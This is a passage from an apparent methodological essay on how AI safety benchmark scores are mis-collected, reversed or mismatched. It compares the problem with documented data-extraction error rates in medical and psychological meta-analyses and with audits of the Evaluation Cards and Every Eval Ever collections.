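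A collector who trusted the institute's definition would wrongly reverse the virology column by subtracting each score from 100. Claude Opus 4.7 would then fall behind GPT-5.5. The published averages, where lower is better, are 34.8 for Opus and 42.3 for GPT-5.5, and the virology test accounts for 6.95 points of that 7.5-point lead. After the reversal, the averages would be 37.4 for Opus and 31.0 for GPT-5.5. Grok 4.3 would fall from third place to seventh out of eight.

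The AI Safety Index takes other composites as inputs. Its section on current harms includes HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's index. The first three score safer models higher and the last scores them lower, which the institute marks with the words "Lower = Better". A program that missed those words, divided the last score by 100 and averaged all four would get this result:

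| Model | Mean as printed | Oriented mean |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.697 | 0.773 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0.751 | 0.719 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.719 | 0.696 |

Opus drops from first place to fourth, and Qwen rises from third to first. The two models have the same total on the other three composites, so their relative order depends only on the reversed score.

The institute doesn't calculate such a mean. Its reviewers decide how much each indicator matters, and they grade each company only in the areas they know. The institute averages those grades within each area and then across areas. Human readers can notice a label or an odd result that a program would miss. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro's AIR-Bench average is listed as 0.77, although its scores in the four areas of that test range from 0.81 to 0.85. An average can't be lower than all of its parts, so at least one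 of those figures must be wrong or come from a different run. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and sets no fixed weights, outsiders can't tell whether this affected Google DeepMind's grade.

### Metrics that disagree even when oriented

Safety benchmarks can rank the same models differently even when every score is oriented so that higher is safer. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports this for 18 models on three benchmarks of AI agents. The choice of tests can therefore decide the ranking. An early analysis of seven models also suggested a trade-off between safety on two of the benchmarks, with a rank correlation of -0.64. With all 18 models the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off seems to have come from the small sample.

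Tests in a composite sometimes disagree because their scores run in opposite directions. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines a composite of three tests. Two of them, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, use harmful requests, and the third, OR-Bench-Hard, uses harmless requests that sound harmful. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score, so that all three scores rose with a model's readiness to refuse, made the composite more coherent and allowed a sample of 25 questions to reproduce it more accurately. The reversal helped more than careful selection of the questions did.

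But the coherent version measures strictness rather than safety, because it marks a model down for answering harmless requests.

*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that the ranking also depends on the mix of harmful and harmless requests. Suppose a cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests and 15% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 90% and 2%. If 80% of the test requests are harmless, the permissive model responds correctly 96.4% of the time and the cautious one 87.8%. If 80% are harmful, the cautious model does better, with 96.2% against 91.6%, even though neither test has a direction error.

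### What a useful summary needs

The simplest argument for composite scores is that few people can absorb the evidence without them. The AI Safety Index has 37 indicators for each of nine companies, which makes 333 entries, many of them long paragraphs. A buyer who has one afternoon to choose a model will summarise them somehow, and a published formula is easier to check than a general impression.

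A composite can't replace a limit on a serious risk, though. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that any weighted average can rank one system above another that is better on a critical measure. With three equally weighted measures, a system that scores 100, 100 and 0 averages 66.7 and ranks above one that scores 60 on all three. In the HELM Safety table, GLM 5.1 ranks above DeepSeek V4 Pro, by 0.81 to 0.80, despite scoring 0.46 to DeepSeek's 0.90 on XSTest. The paper proposes setting the limits first and using the composite only to rank the systems that meet them. With a limit of 20% on attack success, model B from the first example would not qualify, despite its mean of 82.3.

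The formula itself can also make weaknesses harder to hide. HiveTrace ranks guardrails, the filters that screen messages for harmful content. It orients two error rates by turning them into the share of safe content that a filter lets through (*a*) and the share of harmful content that it catches (*b*), then takes their harmonic mean:

score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

The harmonic mean gives a filter that blocks everything a score of 0, whereas a plain mean would give it 50%. The harmonic mean also makes a direction error more obvious. A filter with an error rate of 2% on both sides should score 98%, but if a collector forgets to subtract one of the error rates from 100%, the harmonic mean falls to about 4%. A plain mean would fall to 50%, which might be mistaken for the score of a mediocre filter.

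Many composite scores with the same label combine results by different rules, according to *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks. Even within one paper, the labels of different composites can be almost identical. *Yuvion LLM* (2026) reports both "Avg." and "Avg.*" for one of its safety tests, and "Avg.*" leaves out spam. A program that ignores punctuation when matching names would treat the two as the same score.

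## How often meta-analysts copy numbers wrongly

Medical researchers have been counting mistakes in copied results for about twenty years, mostly by checking meta-analyses. A meta-analysis extracts results from many earlier studies and combines them statistically. It is usually part of a systematic review, which gathers the studies on a question by a stated method. Like someone collecting safety scores, a meta-analyst has to find the right number among dozens in each report, work out what it measures and whether higher is better or worse, and enter it in a table. The original reports remain available, so other researchers can repeat the extraction years later and count the differences.

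### Putting different scales on one footing

Two trials of a treatment for depression may use questionnaires with different ranges. To combine them, meta-analysts divide each result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the patients' scores are spread. This gives the standardised mean difference, or SMD:

SMD = (mean of the treated group - mean of the comparison group) / pooled standard deviation

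The pooled standard deviation is an estimate from both groups together. An SMD of 0.5 means the groups' averages are half a standard deviation apart, which is a lot in medicine. For example, inhaled steroids improve asthma symptoms by an SMD of 0.49, according to *Disagreements in meta-analyses using outcomes measured on continuous or rating scales* (Tendal, Higgins and colleagues, 2009).

Dividing by the standard deviation removes differences in scale but not in direction. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), in the handbook of Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, explains how to correct this. If a higher score means worse depression on one scale and milder depression on another, the reviewer has to multiply the averages from one set of studies by -1, or subtract them from the scale's maximum, before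 standardising. The standard deviation stays the same. Cochrane requires this correction, and its reviewers must also explain which way the scores run and report any reversal.

Here is the rule applied to two invented trials:

| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A higher score means | Worse depression | Milder depression |
| Mean, treated group | 20 | 60 |
| Mean, comparison group | 24 | 55 |
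| Standard deviation | 8 | 10 |
| SMD before alignment | -0.5 | +0.5 |
| SMD after multiplying trial 2's means by -1 | -0.5 | -0.5 |

The treatment works equally well in both trials, but a reviewer who doesn't make the two scales run in the same direction will average -0.5 and +0.5 and report that it has no effect.

A reviewer can also reverse a result without changing the scale. Some trials report how much patients changed during treatment, which can be calculated as the last score minus the first or the first minus the last. For a yes-or-no outcome, a reviewer can count either the patients who recovered or those who did not. Switching between these counts turns an odds ratio into its reciprocal, which carries the same information, but it can substantially change the size of the effect a risk ratio shows. If a treatment cuts the risk of a harm from 4% to 2%, the risk ratio is 0.5 for the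 harm and 98/96, or about 1.02, for its absence.

Other mistakes affect the divisor. A standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an average, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the group's size. In a trial with 25 patients per group, dividing by the standard error instead of the standard deviation makes the SMD five times too large. Cochrane also advises reviewers not to mix SMDs based on final scores with SMDs based on changes in score, because the two have different spreads. If final scores have a standard deviation of 10 and changes have a standard deviation of 5, the same 5-point benefit gives an SMD of 0.5 with final scores and 1.0 with changes.

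### How many numbers are wrong

Estimates of the share of wrong numbers depend heavily on what the checkers count as wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked 10,386 trials in 201 systematic reviews of the harms of medical treatments. Each trial contributes four numbers: the size of the two groups and how many people in each suffered the harm. Xu and colleagues compared the review's numbers with the trial's publications, its registry entry and the manufacturer's website, and recorded any mismatch as an error unless the reviewers had obtained unpublished data from the people who ran the trial.

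By this standard, 17.0% of the trials had an error. Xu and colleagues sorted the 1,762 errors into five types:

| Type | What happened | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | The value is wrong | 482 cases of heart failure instead of 68; the 482 belonged to another outcome | 49.2% |
| Ambiguous | Nobody can tell where the value came from | 9 and 17 patients with heart failure, from a trial that reported only 14 cardiac events of any kind | 29.9% |
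| Zero assumption | The trial did not report the harm, and the reviewer entered zero | No severe infections in either group, in a trial without that outcome | 12.5% |
| Misidentification | The reviewer left out a relevant trial, included an unsuitable one or counted one twice | Two publications of one trial, entered as two trials | 6.5% |
| Mismatching | The values are right but in the wrong groups | Groups of 55 and 53 patients, entered as 53 and 55 | 1.9% |

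The zero assumption is like storing a missing safety score as zero. Counting the two publications as two trials is similar to a program collecting a suite's average along with the scores that make it up. Mismatching, the type of error closest to an inversion, affected only 33 trials, or about one in 315.

Only some of the 17% are plain copying mistakes. Wrong values and swapped groups account for 900 trials, or 8.7% of all those checked. An ambiguous entry may be correct, if the reviewer had a good reason that the review doesn't mention. The 17% is also a share of trials, and a trial counts if just one of its four numbers is wrong, so the share of individual numbers that are wrong must be lower.

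The error rate was 19.9% in reviews of drugs and 8.9% in reviews of other treatments, mostly surgery and devices. Xu and colleagues suggest that this is because drug harms are defined more vaguely. Liver damage from a drug, for example, is harder to define than bleeding during an operation. A letter responding to the study, *Reporting of adverse events in clinical trials*, attributes much of the problem to the trials themselves, which often define harms poorly. *Conducting separate reviews of benefits and harms could improve systematic reviews* (2023) adds that mistakes are especially common when reviewers have to translate each trial's terms into a shared classification.

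Psychologists have found a similar error rate using a different definition of error. Maassen, van Assen and colleagues (2020), in *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology*, tried to recalculate 500 results from 33 meta-analyses, following the method that each meta-analysis described. They counted a result as incorrect if their own result differed from it by at least 0.049 on the SMD scale, or 0.025 for a correlation. They reproduced 55% of the results and found 15% incorrect. They could not tell which figures the meta-analysts had used for another 19%, and the original study lacked enough information for the remaining 11%.

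Maassen and colleagues failed to reproduce 57% of the SMDs but only 33% of the correlations. Meta-analysts can often copy correlations straight from the page, but calculating an SMD takes several steps, and an error can occur at each one.

Experience seems to reduce errors less than one might expect. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found six studies on the subject. In one, by Horton and colleagues, the typical error rate was between 24% and 28% regardless of experience, although people who had worked on more reviews finished sooner. Xu and colleagues reported the lowest rates in this literature, from 0.5% to 5.4% per extractor, after double-checking the work of their own four extractors, who were experienced and had practised on a sample.

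### How many reviews contain an error

A long review has many chances for a mistake, so the share of reviews with at least one error is much higher than the share of numbers that are wrong. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 17% of trials had an error, but 66.8% of the 829 meta-analyses included at least one such trial, and 85.1% of the 201 reviews included at least one such meta-analysis.

The average meta-analysis in the sample had 12.5 trials. If each trial independently had a 17% chance of an error, a meta-analysis of that size would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one (1 - 0.83^12.5). The true share of meta-analyses with an error is probably lower, because errors cluster in some reviews and many meta-analyses are smaller than average.

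Earlier studies of Cochrane reviews and similar work found comparable shares. In 2005, Jones and colleagues reported errors in 20 of 34 Cochrane reviews, or 59%. They gave no figures for the size of the errors. As Tendal and colleagues point out, this means nobody can judge how often the errors were important.

In 2007, Gøtzsche and colleagues checked 27 meta-analyses that used standardized mean differences (SMDs), 16 of them from Cochrane. They picked two trials at random from each and extracted the data again. In 17 of the meta-analyses (63%), at least one of the two trials had an error. In 10 (37%), the error moved the SMD by more than 0.1, which matters because many common treatments have effects of only 0.1 to 0.5 compared with a placebo. These are minimum figures, since the trials they didn't check could also have had errors.

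### Disagreements that nobody can call mistakes

Two careful people can extract different numbers from the same report without either being wrong. Tendal and colleagues tested this in 2009 by giving five experienced methodologists and five doctoral students the same 45 trials from ten Cochrane reviews. They worked in separate rooms for a week, with each review's protocol (its plan, written in advance) but without the finished review.

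They counted two people as agreeing if their SMDs and confidence intervals differed by less than 0.1. Pairs agreed on 53% of the trials and 31% of the pooled results. The methodologists agreed more often than the students on single trials (61% versus 46%), but only slightly more often on pooled results (33% versus 27%). More than a quarter of the pairs differed by at least 0.5 on a pooled result, as much as the whole effect of inhaled steroids on asthma.

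Most of the disagreement came from choices, such as which date to use or how to handle missing data. One protocol specified "long term" results, meaning after more than 26 weeks. Of the two trials in that review, one had results for two suitable dates and the other for three, and the ten people between them used every one. Another trial's report gave no standard deviations. All five students excluded the trial, while the five methodologists estimated five different values. The methodologists' SMDs for it ran from -1.82, a huge effect, to +0.34, in the opposite direction, though one methodologist had also chosen a different date.

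Tendal, Nüesch and colleagues (2011), in *Multiplicity of data in trial reports and the reliability of meta-analyses*, measured how much such choices could change a result. They extracted every number that fitted the protocols of 19 meta-analyses, covering 83 trials. About a third of the trials had results for several dates, about a third on several scales, and 29% had several treatment or comparison groups. For each meta-analysis, a computer then picked one eligible result per trial at random and combined the results, repeating the process 10,000 times.

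Eighteen of the 19 meta-analyses had at least one trial with several eligible results. Among those 18, the typical gap between the lowest and highest pooled SMD was 0.40. In one example, on drugs for anxiety, the choice of date alone moved the SMD from -0.76, a large benefit, to 0.05, almost no benefit.

This freedom would let a reviewer pick flattering results, but the study contains little evidence that reviewers did so. In 12 of the 19 cases, the published result was more favourable to the treatment than the middle of the random results, which could easily be chance.

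Collectors face the same choice when a system card lists half a dozen attack success rates for one model.

Newer studies suggest that poor records of these choices still often make checking difficult. *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research* (2026) checked meta-analyses of whether weak electric currents through the scalp help people learn movements. The researchers reproduced or came close to only 16 of 47 results. They usually could not tell how the meta-analysts had calculated a result, so they had to try different figures until one fitted.

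Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, re-extracted 5,703 results from 246 studies of animals' sexual signals, such as bright plumage. They compared the old and new numbers for the 30 meta-analyses with enough entries in common and found many discrepancies, though these were small. They also found that some meta-analysts had broken their own stated rules about what to include. They decline to say that their numbers are more correct than the originals.

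### How many conclusions change

Errors change conclusions much less often than they occur. Jones and colleagues reported that every data-handling error they found changed a summary result, but none changed a review's conclusions. Maassen and colleagues' corrections slightly changed 13 of the 33 meta-analyses they checked. Pollo and colleagues also found discrepancies but would still interpret all of the meta-analyses the same way. The research methods blog Data Colada mentions a 2023 meta-analysis by researchers who later found mistakes in how they had coded its results. They were correcting it, and its major conclusions did not change.

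The studies by Gøtzsche and Xu found the most serious problems. Gøtzsche and colleagues fully recalculated the ten meta-analyses in which they had already found an error above 0.1. Seven had a wrong pooled result. One of these was later retracted, and in two others a statistically significant difference appeared or disappeared. The seven make up about a quarter of the 27 meta-analyses in the study, and the team did not fully check the other 17.

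Xu and colleagues recalculated 288 meta-analyses whose errors they could correct. The pooled effect changed direction in 10 of them (3.5%), and 19 (6.6%) gained or lost statistical significance. The effect moved by at least 20% in 37 and by at least 50% in 13.

The 3.5% applies to meta-analyses known to contain errors. Adding the 275 in which Xu and colleagues found none lowers the rate to 10 reversals in 563, or 1.8%. The remaining 266 contained ambiguous errors, which nobody can correct, so their true results are unknown.

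Many changes of direction are also minor. A risk ratio of 1 means no effect, and in one published example the correction moved the ratio from 0.92 to 1.11, neither of which was statistically distinguishable from 1. But in another example the change was much larger. A meta-analysis had found that a treatment almost quadrupled the odds of a harm, with an odds ratio of 3.82. With the correct data, the ratio was 0.93, so the apparent increase disappeared.

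In eight of the ten reversals, the error had made a beneficial effect look harmful. With only ten cases, this pattern may be due to chance.

Pooling itself explains much of the gap between errors and changed conclusions. Suppose *n* trials of equal size all find the same effect and a reviewer reverses one of them. The pooled effect is then:

pooled effect = true effect × (1 - 2/*n*)

If a meta-analyst copies one trial's result with the wrong sign, the pooled effect shrinks. When all the trials found the same effect and count equally, it shrinks by a sixth with 12 trials, which would change few readers' minds, but disappears with two. In Tendal and colleagues' 2009 experiment, the review with the most extreme disagreements had only two trials.

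Copying errors can distort results more when harms are rare. Xu and colleagues describe a trial with 50 patients in each group, in which two treated patients and one untreated patient died. The risk ratio is 2, but it falls to 1 if a reviewer enters one death instead of two for the treated group. Safety scores near zero are just as sensitive to such errors. A model that gives 1 unsafe response in 1,000 looks twice as risky if somebody enters 2 instead of 1.

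### Error rates that changed as people copied them

The research on copying errors also contains copying errors. They involve the same three measures: how many numbers are wrong, how many reviews contain at least one error, and how many results change because of errors.

Mathes and colleagues report that 63% of the 27 meta-analyses that Gøtzsche checked had a trial whose standardized mean difference was off by more than 0.1. The correct figure is 37%, or 10 of the 27, a count given in a 2009 study by a team that included Tendal and Gøtzsche. The 63% is the share with an error of any size.

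Xu and colleagues report the seven wrong results out of ten as 70% and attribute them to a later study of ten systematic reviews. According to Tendal and colleagues, they come from the 2007 study. Gøtzsche and colleagues had chosen those ten reviews because they already knew of a large error in each. Without that context, 70% looks like the share of all reviews that are wrong.

The figures for Jones's study vary too. Xu and Tendal both report errors in 20 of 34 reviews. Mathes and colleagues mention 42 reviews in their text and 34 in their table, and say half had errors. The half may be rounded from 20 out of 42, which is 48%.

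The abstract of Mathes and colleagues' review mentions a high rate of extraction errors, "up to 50%". *Web-Based Software Tools for Systematic Literature Review in Medicine* states that the error rate for extraction by one person "has even reached 50%" in tests. A reader would conclude that people copy half of all numbers wrongly. If the figure comes from Mathes and colleagues, it is a misreading, because their 50% is the share of reviews with at least one error.

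Specialists writing about this very problem made these mistakes. In each case the digits were close or identical, but the description of what was counted changed.

### Reversals in the copy and reversals in the original

Few of these studies count reversed signs separately. Tendal and colleagues' 2009 experiment is the most useful exception, because its ten extractors had to decide for every trial whether a positive or negative result favoured the treatment. Anyone who was unsure could get help from another researcher, who looked up the paper that first described the scale. In 4 of the 45 trials, at least one extractor still misread the direction.

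That is 9% of trials but a much smaller share of decisions. If only one person made the mistake in each case, the error rate was 4 in about 450 decisions, or just under 1%. It would be higher if several people misread the same scale, which seems quite possible when the scale is confusing.

In the same experiment, the only reversed conclusions were for a Cochrane review of supportive therapy for schizophrenia. The published result significantly favoured one group of patients, but four of the ten people got a result that significantly favoured the other. Tendal and colleagues attribute the disagreement on this review to different choices of date, groups and scale, and to whether people excluded one of its two trials, rather than to the four misread scales. Tendal's doctoral thesis, *Standardised mean difference in meta-analyses* (2010), concludes from this and two related studies that extraction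 errors can negate or even reverse a finding.

In psychology, the sign of a result may not indicate better or worse. Replication Index's *Why Most Meta-Analyses (in Psychology) Could Be False* (2026) gives the example of women living longer than men, a difference that is positive if the researcher codes women as 1 and men as 0, and negative if the codes are swapped. Meta-analysts who test a prediction usually give a plus sign to results that support it. Maassen and colleagues followed this convention and had to change the signs in five of their 33 meta-analyses. Two meta-analyses with opposite predictions could therefore print opposite signs for the same finding, and a collector who copied both correctly would record an apparent contradiction.

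The best-documented reversal in medicine happened before any meta-analyst extracted the data. Researchers in Baltimore randomly assigned 240 hospital patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a serious lung condition, to usual care or to a three-month programme that helped them manage their illness. The first reported results were excellent. HCPLive's *Self care COPD program lowered hospital readmissions* described scores on a health questionnaire where higher scores mean worse health. The score fell by 1.53 points in the programme and rose by 5.44 with usual care.

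The researchers later found that they had the groups the wrong way round. The original data file labelled them 1 and 2, and somebody reversed them while converting the labels to 0 and 1, according to *Notice of Retraction due to a programming error* (2019). The data analyst had run test programs, but these displayed only a variable called "arm", without the group names, so nothing looked odd. JAMA, which had published the trial, retracted it and published a new version. The corrected results showed no benefit and possible harm, as NEJM Journal Watch reported.

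A meta-analyst who copied the numbers correctly from the first version of the article would have recorded a harmful programme as helpful, and checking the entry against that article would not have revealed the error. An AI developer could make the equivalent mistake by mixing up two models' results before publishing the model card, and no one collecting the scores could detect it from the card alone.

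### What carries over to AI safety scores

These studies show that trained people, working on questions that matter to patients, often get numbers wrong. Predicting errors in AI tables from their rates is much harder. If scores in Every Eval Ever were reversed as often as Xu and colleagues found groups swapped, about 700 of its roughly 229,000 results would be reversed. But that assumes the two kinds of work are alike, and they differ in ways that push the rate both up and down.

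Model cards are easier to copy from in one respect, because a developer usually prints the score itself, while a meta-analyst often has to calculate a result from averages, group sizes and standard deviations. Maassen and colleagues' results for correlations are therefore probably a better guide to copying errors with model cards than their results for SMDs. The error rates of the four extractors on Xu's team, 0.5% to 5.4%, may be a better guide still.

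The direction of a score is easier to get wrong in AI safety. Every outcome that Xu and colleagues checked was a harm, so fewer was always better, and a reviewer could reverse a trial's result only by mixing up the groups. A single AI safety table may contain scores for violations, refusals and tone, with higher being better for some and worse for others. Tendal's extractors faced a more similar task because they had to interpret a new scale for each review, but 45 trials are too few to estimate an error rate precisely.

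Meta-analysts also differ from collectors of AI safety scores, who may be volunteers or programs. Meta-analysts usually know the subject and have a written protocol, and most of the reviews in Xu's sample reported that two people had extracted the data. Human errors tend to affect scattered trials, but a program that has stored the wrong direction for a metric will reverse that metric for every model, and again at the next update.

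Incentives may also matter. In psychology, Maassen and colleagues' corrected results were larger than the published ones in 162 cases and smaller in 165, so the mistakes did not favor either direction overall. But a developer that compiles a table of its own and its rivals' scores has a reason to double-check numbers that make its model look bad and accept those that make it look good. Developers may not do this, but the even split in psychology isn't evidence that they don't.

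The low rate of changed conclusions is the medical finding least likely to apply to AI safety scores. It depends on pooling, which lets a dozen correct trials outweigh a reversed one. A dashboard usually shows one score for each model on each test, so there are no other results to offset a reversed score.

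## What is known about errors in collected AI results

Medical researchers learned how often copied results are wrong by extracting them again. Nobody seems to have done this for a large collection of AI scores. Researchers have instead measured how much information the collections lack, how often two reports of the same score disagree, and how well programs match names and read papers.

### Missing settings

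In June 2026, Reuel and colleagues audited the 101,955 results behind their Evaluation Cards website, which came from 30 organisations and covered 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, then checked whether each came with the settings needed to rerun the test. For most tests they looked only for the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, and the maximum length of a response. For tests of agents they also looked for the testing software, the agent's plan and the limits on its work.

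At least one setting was missing from 48,698 combinations, or 96.5%. Maximum length was missing from 95.6% and temperature from 93.9%. No agent test came with a plan or limits. Gaps were about as common for the best-known models and benchmarks. At least one setting was missing from 95% of the 213 results for GPT-5 and 98% of the 5,079 results on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU.

The collection had results from both the developer and an outsider for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers document their tests less well. They may be right, but the audit examined the collected records rather than the model cards, so if a developer printed the temperature in a footnote and a collector left it out, the audit would count it as missing.

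The audit also found that the typical benchmark had only 3 of the 28 documentation fields (10.7%). This figure depends heavily on a separate program that writes benchmark descriptions, because only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, documentation was 93% complete for those with a description and 11% complete for the rest.

These percentages are not error rates, because a score can be correct even if its temperature is not reported, and full documentation does not guarantee that a score's direction is right.

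### When two organisations report the same score

Disagreements between reports are closer to evidence of error. Reuel and colleagues flag reports that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or 5 points on a percentage scale. They apply this rule separately to one organisation's results under different settings and to results from different organisations. When comparing organisations, they first average each one's results if it has several.

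The collection had 181 groups in which more than one organisation had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. The gap between reported scores exceeded the threshold in 94 of them (51.9%). For example, three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Llama 3.2 scored 20.9% on MMLU-Pro according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so those two figures may belong to different models.

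The audit also gives a much lower figure for the same disagreements, 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with several reporters. There are about 900 such pairs, but the 181 groups can cover at most 181 of them. The other 700 or so apparently had no metric that two organisations shared, so they could not show a disagreement, but they count in the denominator. The 51.9% figure is therefore the better measure of how often comparable reports conflict.

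It still overstates how often somebody made a mistake, because two correct scores can differ when they come from different variants. The rule also doesn't account for chance. If two organisations each ask a model 100 questions, and it gets half of such questions right, their results will differ by more than 5 points over 40% of the time.

The same rule can be too lenient for safety scores. Unsafe rates of 1% and 5% would pass because they differ by only 4 points, although the second is five times the first.

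The 5-point rule would catch most reversed scores if a correct second report existed, because reversing a percentage moves it by more than 5 points unless the true value is between 47.5% and 52.5%. But 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the collection have only one reporter, so there is usually no second report to compare with a reversed score. Private tests, such as a developer's own checks of its content policy, may never get a second reporter.

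A second report can also create a new wrong number. According to the user guide by Reuel and colleagues, the website's summary view shows the median when a model has several results on a benchmark. With two results, the median is halfway between them. If the two Llama 3.2 figures were the only ones, the site would show about 41%, which neither organisation measured. An unsafe rate of 3% and a reversed copy of 97% would appear as 50%. A second correct report of 3% would bring the median back to 3%.

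### How well a program matches names

All of these counts depend on a program matching records that describe the same thing. Reuel and colleagues' program looks up each name in a list of aliases, first exactly as written and then in the simplified forms described earlier. It also splits a phrase like "accuracy on GPQA" into a metric and a benchmark. If nothing matches, it keeps the original name and lists it for a person to review. It ignores suffixes that mark compressed copies of a model, so it assigns a compressed copy's score to the original model, even though compression can change how a model behaves.

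Reuel and colleagues tested the program by sampling 200 names of each type and judging the matches by hand. The program was right for 98.3% of models, 77.4% of benchmarks and 86.7% of metrics. With exactly 200 names, each name would count for half a percentage point and none of these figures would be possible, so some names must have been left out of the calculation. The team had also refined the matching rules on the same collection, so the program may do worse on new data.

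A result is useful only if all three names are right. Multiplying the percentages gives:

0.983 × 0.774 × 0.867 = 0.66

About a third of results would then have at least one wrong name. This is only an illustration, because it assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. The share would be 38% if they never occurred together, and 23% if they overlapped as much as possible, perhaps because a few badly formatted sources caused most of them. The test also sampled names rather than results. MMLU-Pro is one name with thousands of results, and the program is probably better at recognising common names than rare ones.

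Matching errors that merge different benchmarks create false disagreements in the audit, and those that split one benchmark into two hide its second reporter. The 98.2% figure for pairs with a single reporter may therefore be somewhat too high, and the 51.9% figure could be wrong in either direction.

A wrong metric name could also reverse a score's meaning. In an example record from the website, the direction appears once for each metric, above the models' scores. If the program matched a harm rate to an accuracy metric, the harm rate would appear under the heading "higher is better".

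Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, also made mistakes when it sorted the 635 benchmarks into 18 categories using only their names. It put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade answers, under law, and PathMCQA, a set of pathology questions, under common-sense reasoning. It also labelled AlignBench a safety benchmark, although the reviewers considered it a test of general ability. The reviewers changed 17 entries (2.7%) and left four others as ambiguous, but there may be more mistakes they didn't notice.

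Five of the 17 changes affected the safety category. The reviewers removed AlignBench and added four tests of hacking skill. A high score on a hacking test can be a warning, so someone browsing the safety category may find the model that is best at hacking ranked first.

### Gaps in Every Eval Ever

Evaluation Cards takes its results from Every Eval Ever, the larger collection described earlier. Batzner and colleagues calculated how often its records include various pieces of information. They worked out a rate for each of the 31 source formats and then averaged the rates:

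| Information | Average share of records that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Address of the source or dataset | 96% |
| Standard identifier for the metric | 77% |
| Sample size | 30% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Maximum response length | 23% |
| Number of parameters | 3% |
| Model licence | 3% |

The metric identifier matters most for getting a score's direction right, because a collector can use it to look up whether higher is better. On average across formats, about a quarter of records lack one.

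These averages give a format with a handful of results the same weight as one with thousands. The service that ran the model is unknown or missing for 98% of individual results, while the table's average is 73%. The gap is large because one source, the research-paper website alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the results. A systematic mistake in collecting from that site would affect most of the collection.

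Every Eval Ever also keeps some duplicate model names and leaves later users to merge them. Its list of the most tested models has "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" in seventh place with 610 results and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" in eighth with 604. Combined, they would rank second, just ahead of GPT-4.

Every Eval Ever's records have a field for direction, but the automatic validation checks only the form of the value. It can reject a value that is missing or of the wrong type, but it will accept "lower is better" for a test of accuracy. Some of these values come from settings that programmers write by hand. In EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, a programmer marks each metric with "higher_is_better" set to true or false. Every Eval Ever records the opposite property, "lower_is_better", so its converter has to swap the two values. If the original setting were wrong, the converter would pass the error on to the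 results of every model tested with that metric.

Missing data can also be recorded as a zero. When Batzner and colleagues reran published tests, they found that the official answers from Pythia, an older open model, were empty on one reasoning benchmark and had scored zero. Their own run produced real answers with low but non-zero scores. The same converter also records a zero for an individual answer if it finds no score. Either fault makes a model look worse than it is on a reasoning test, but would make it look perfectly safe on a count of harmful responses.

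Batzner and colleagues expect the collection to contain errors and inconsistencies, but they don't estimate how many.

### Programs that read research papers

Copying scores from papers by hand is slow, so researchers have built programs to do it. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) compare ten of them in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*. Most look for a task, a dataset, a metric and sometimes a score, but none of the listed formats includes whether a higher or lower score is better. Papers with Code, a popular leaderboard site, used one program, AxCell.

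Many of these programs keep only the best result from each paper, so a mistake about whether higher or lower is better can cause errors even before anyone ranks the models. If a paper reports harm rates of 2%, 10% and 30%, a program that treats higher scores as better will keep the 30% and discard the other two.

Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) set a tougher test of extraction in *MetaLead*. They recorded 3,568 results from 43 machine-learning papers by hand, then asked eight language models to extract the same results. A complete entry had to give the task, training dataset, test dataset, metric, score and type of experiment. They graded the models with F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of extracted entries that are right with the share of real entries that the model found.

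Here is how Gemini 2.5 Pro did, with and without a list of possible names to choose from:

| What had to match | F1 with a list | F1 without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Complete entry | 48.9 | 25.5 |
| Score alone | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Metric name alone | 81.3 | 63.8 |

The model found most of the numbers but often described them wrongly. Without the list, it was much less reliable on the metric name than on the score, and a collector would need the metric name to find out whether a higher score is better. Its 48.9 was the best result with a list, and the best without one was 30.0, from OpenAI's o4-mini.

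Timmer and colleagues also tried to rebuild 283 leaderboards from the extracted entries. Even when given a list, the best model recovered fewer than half of the leaderboards, and its rankings had little in common with the real ones.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for current models. The grading is so strict that a model can lose credit for a whole entry by adding "(test)" to a dataset's name. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at similar work. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven models extracted measurements of calcium binding from biochemistry articles. On binding strength, the three best models averaged 97.1%, and GPT-5.5 reached 99.5%. The models also found several errors in the dataset that the researchers used as the correct answers.

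The models were less consistent than those averages suggest. Across all seven, 76.4% of the extracted values were right in all five runs, 19.2% in only some, and 4.4% in none. Biochemistry articles differ from model cards, so these rates may not carry over. Even at 99.5% accuracy, about 1,100 of the 229,000 results in Every Eval Ever would be wrong.

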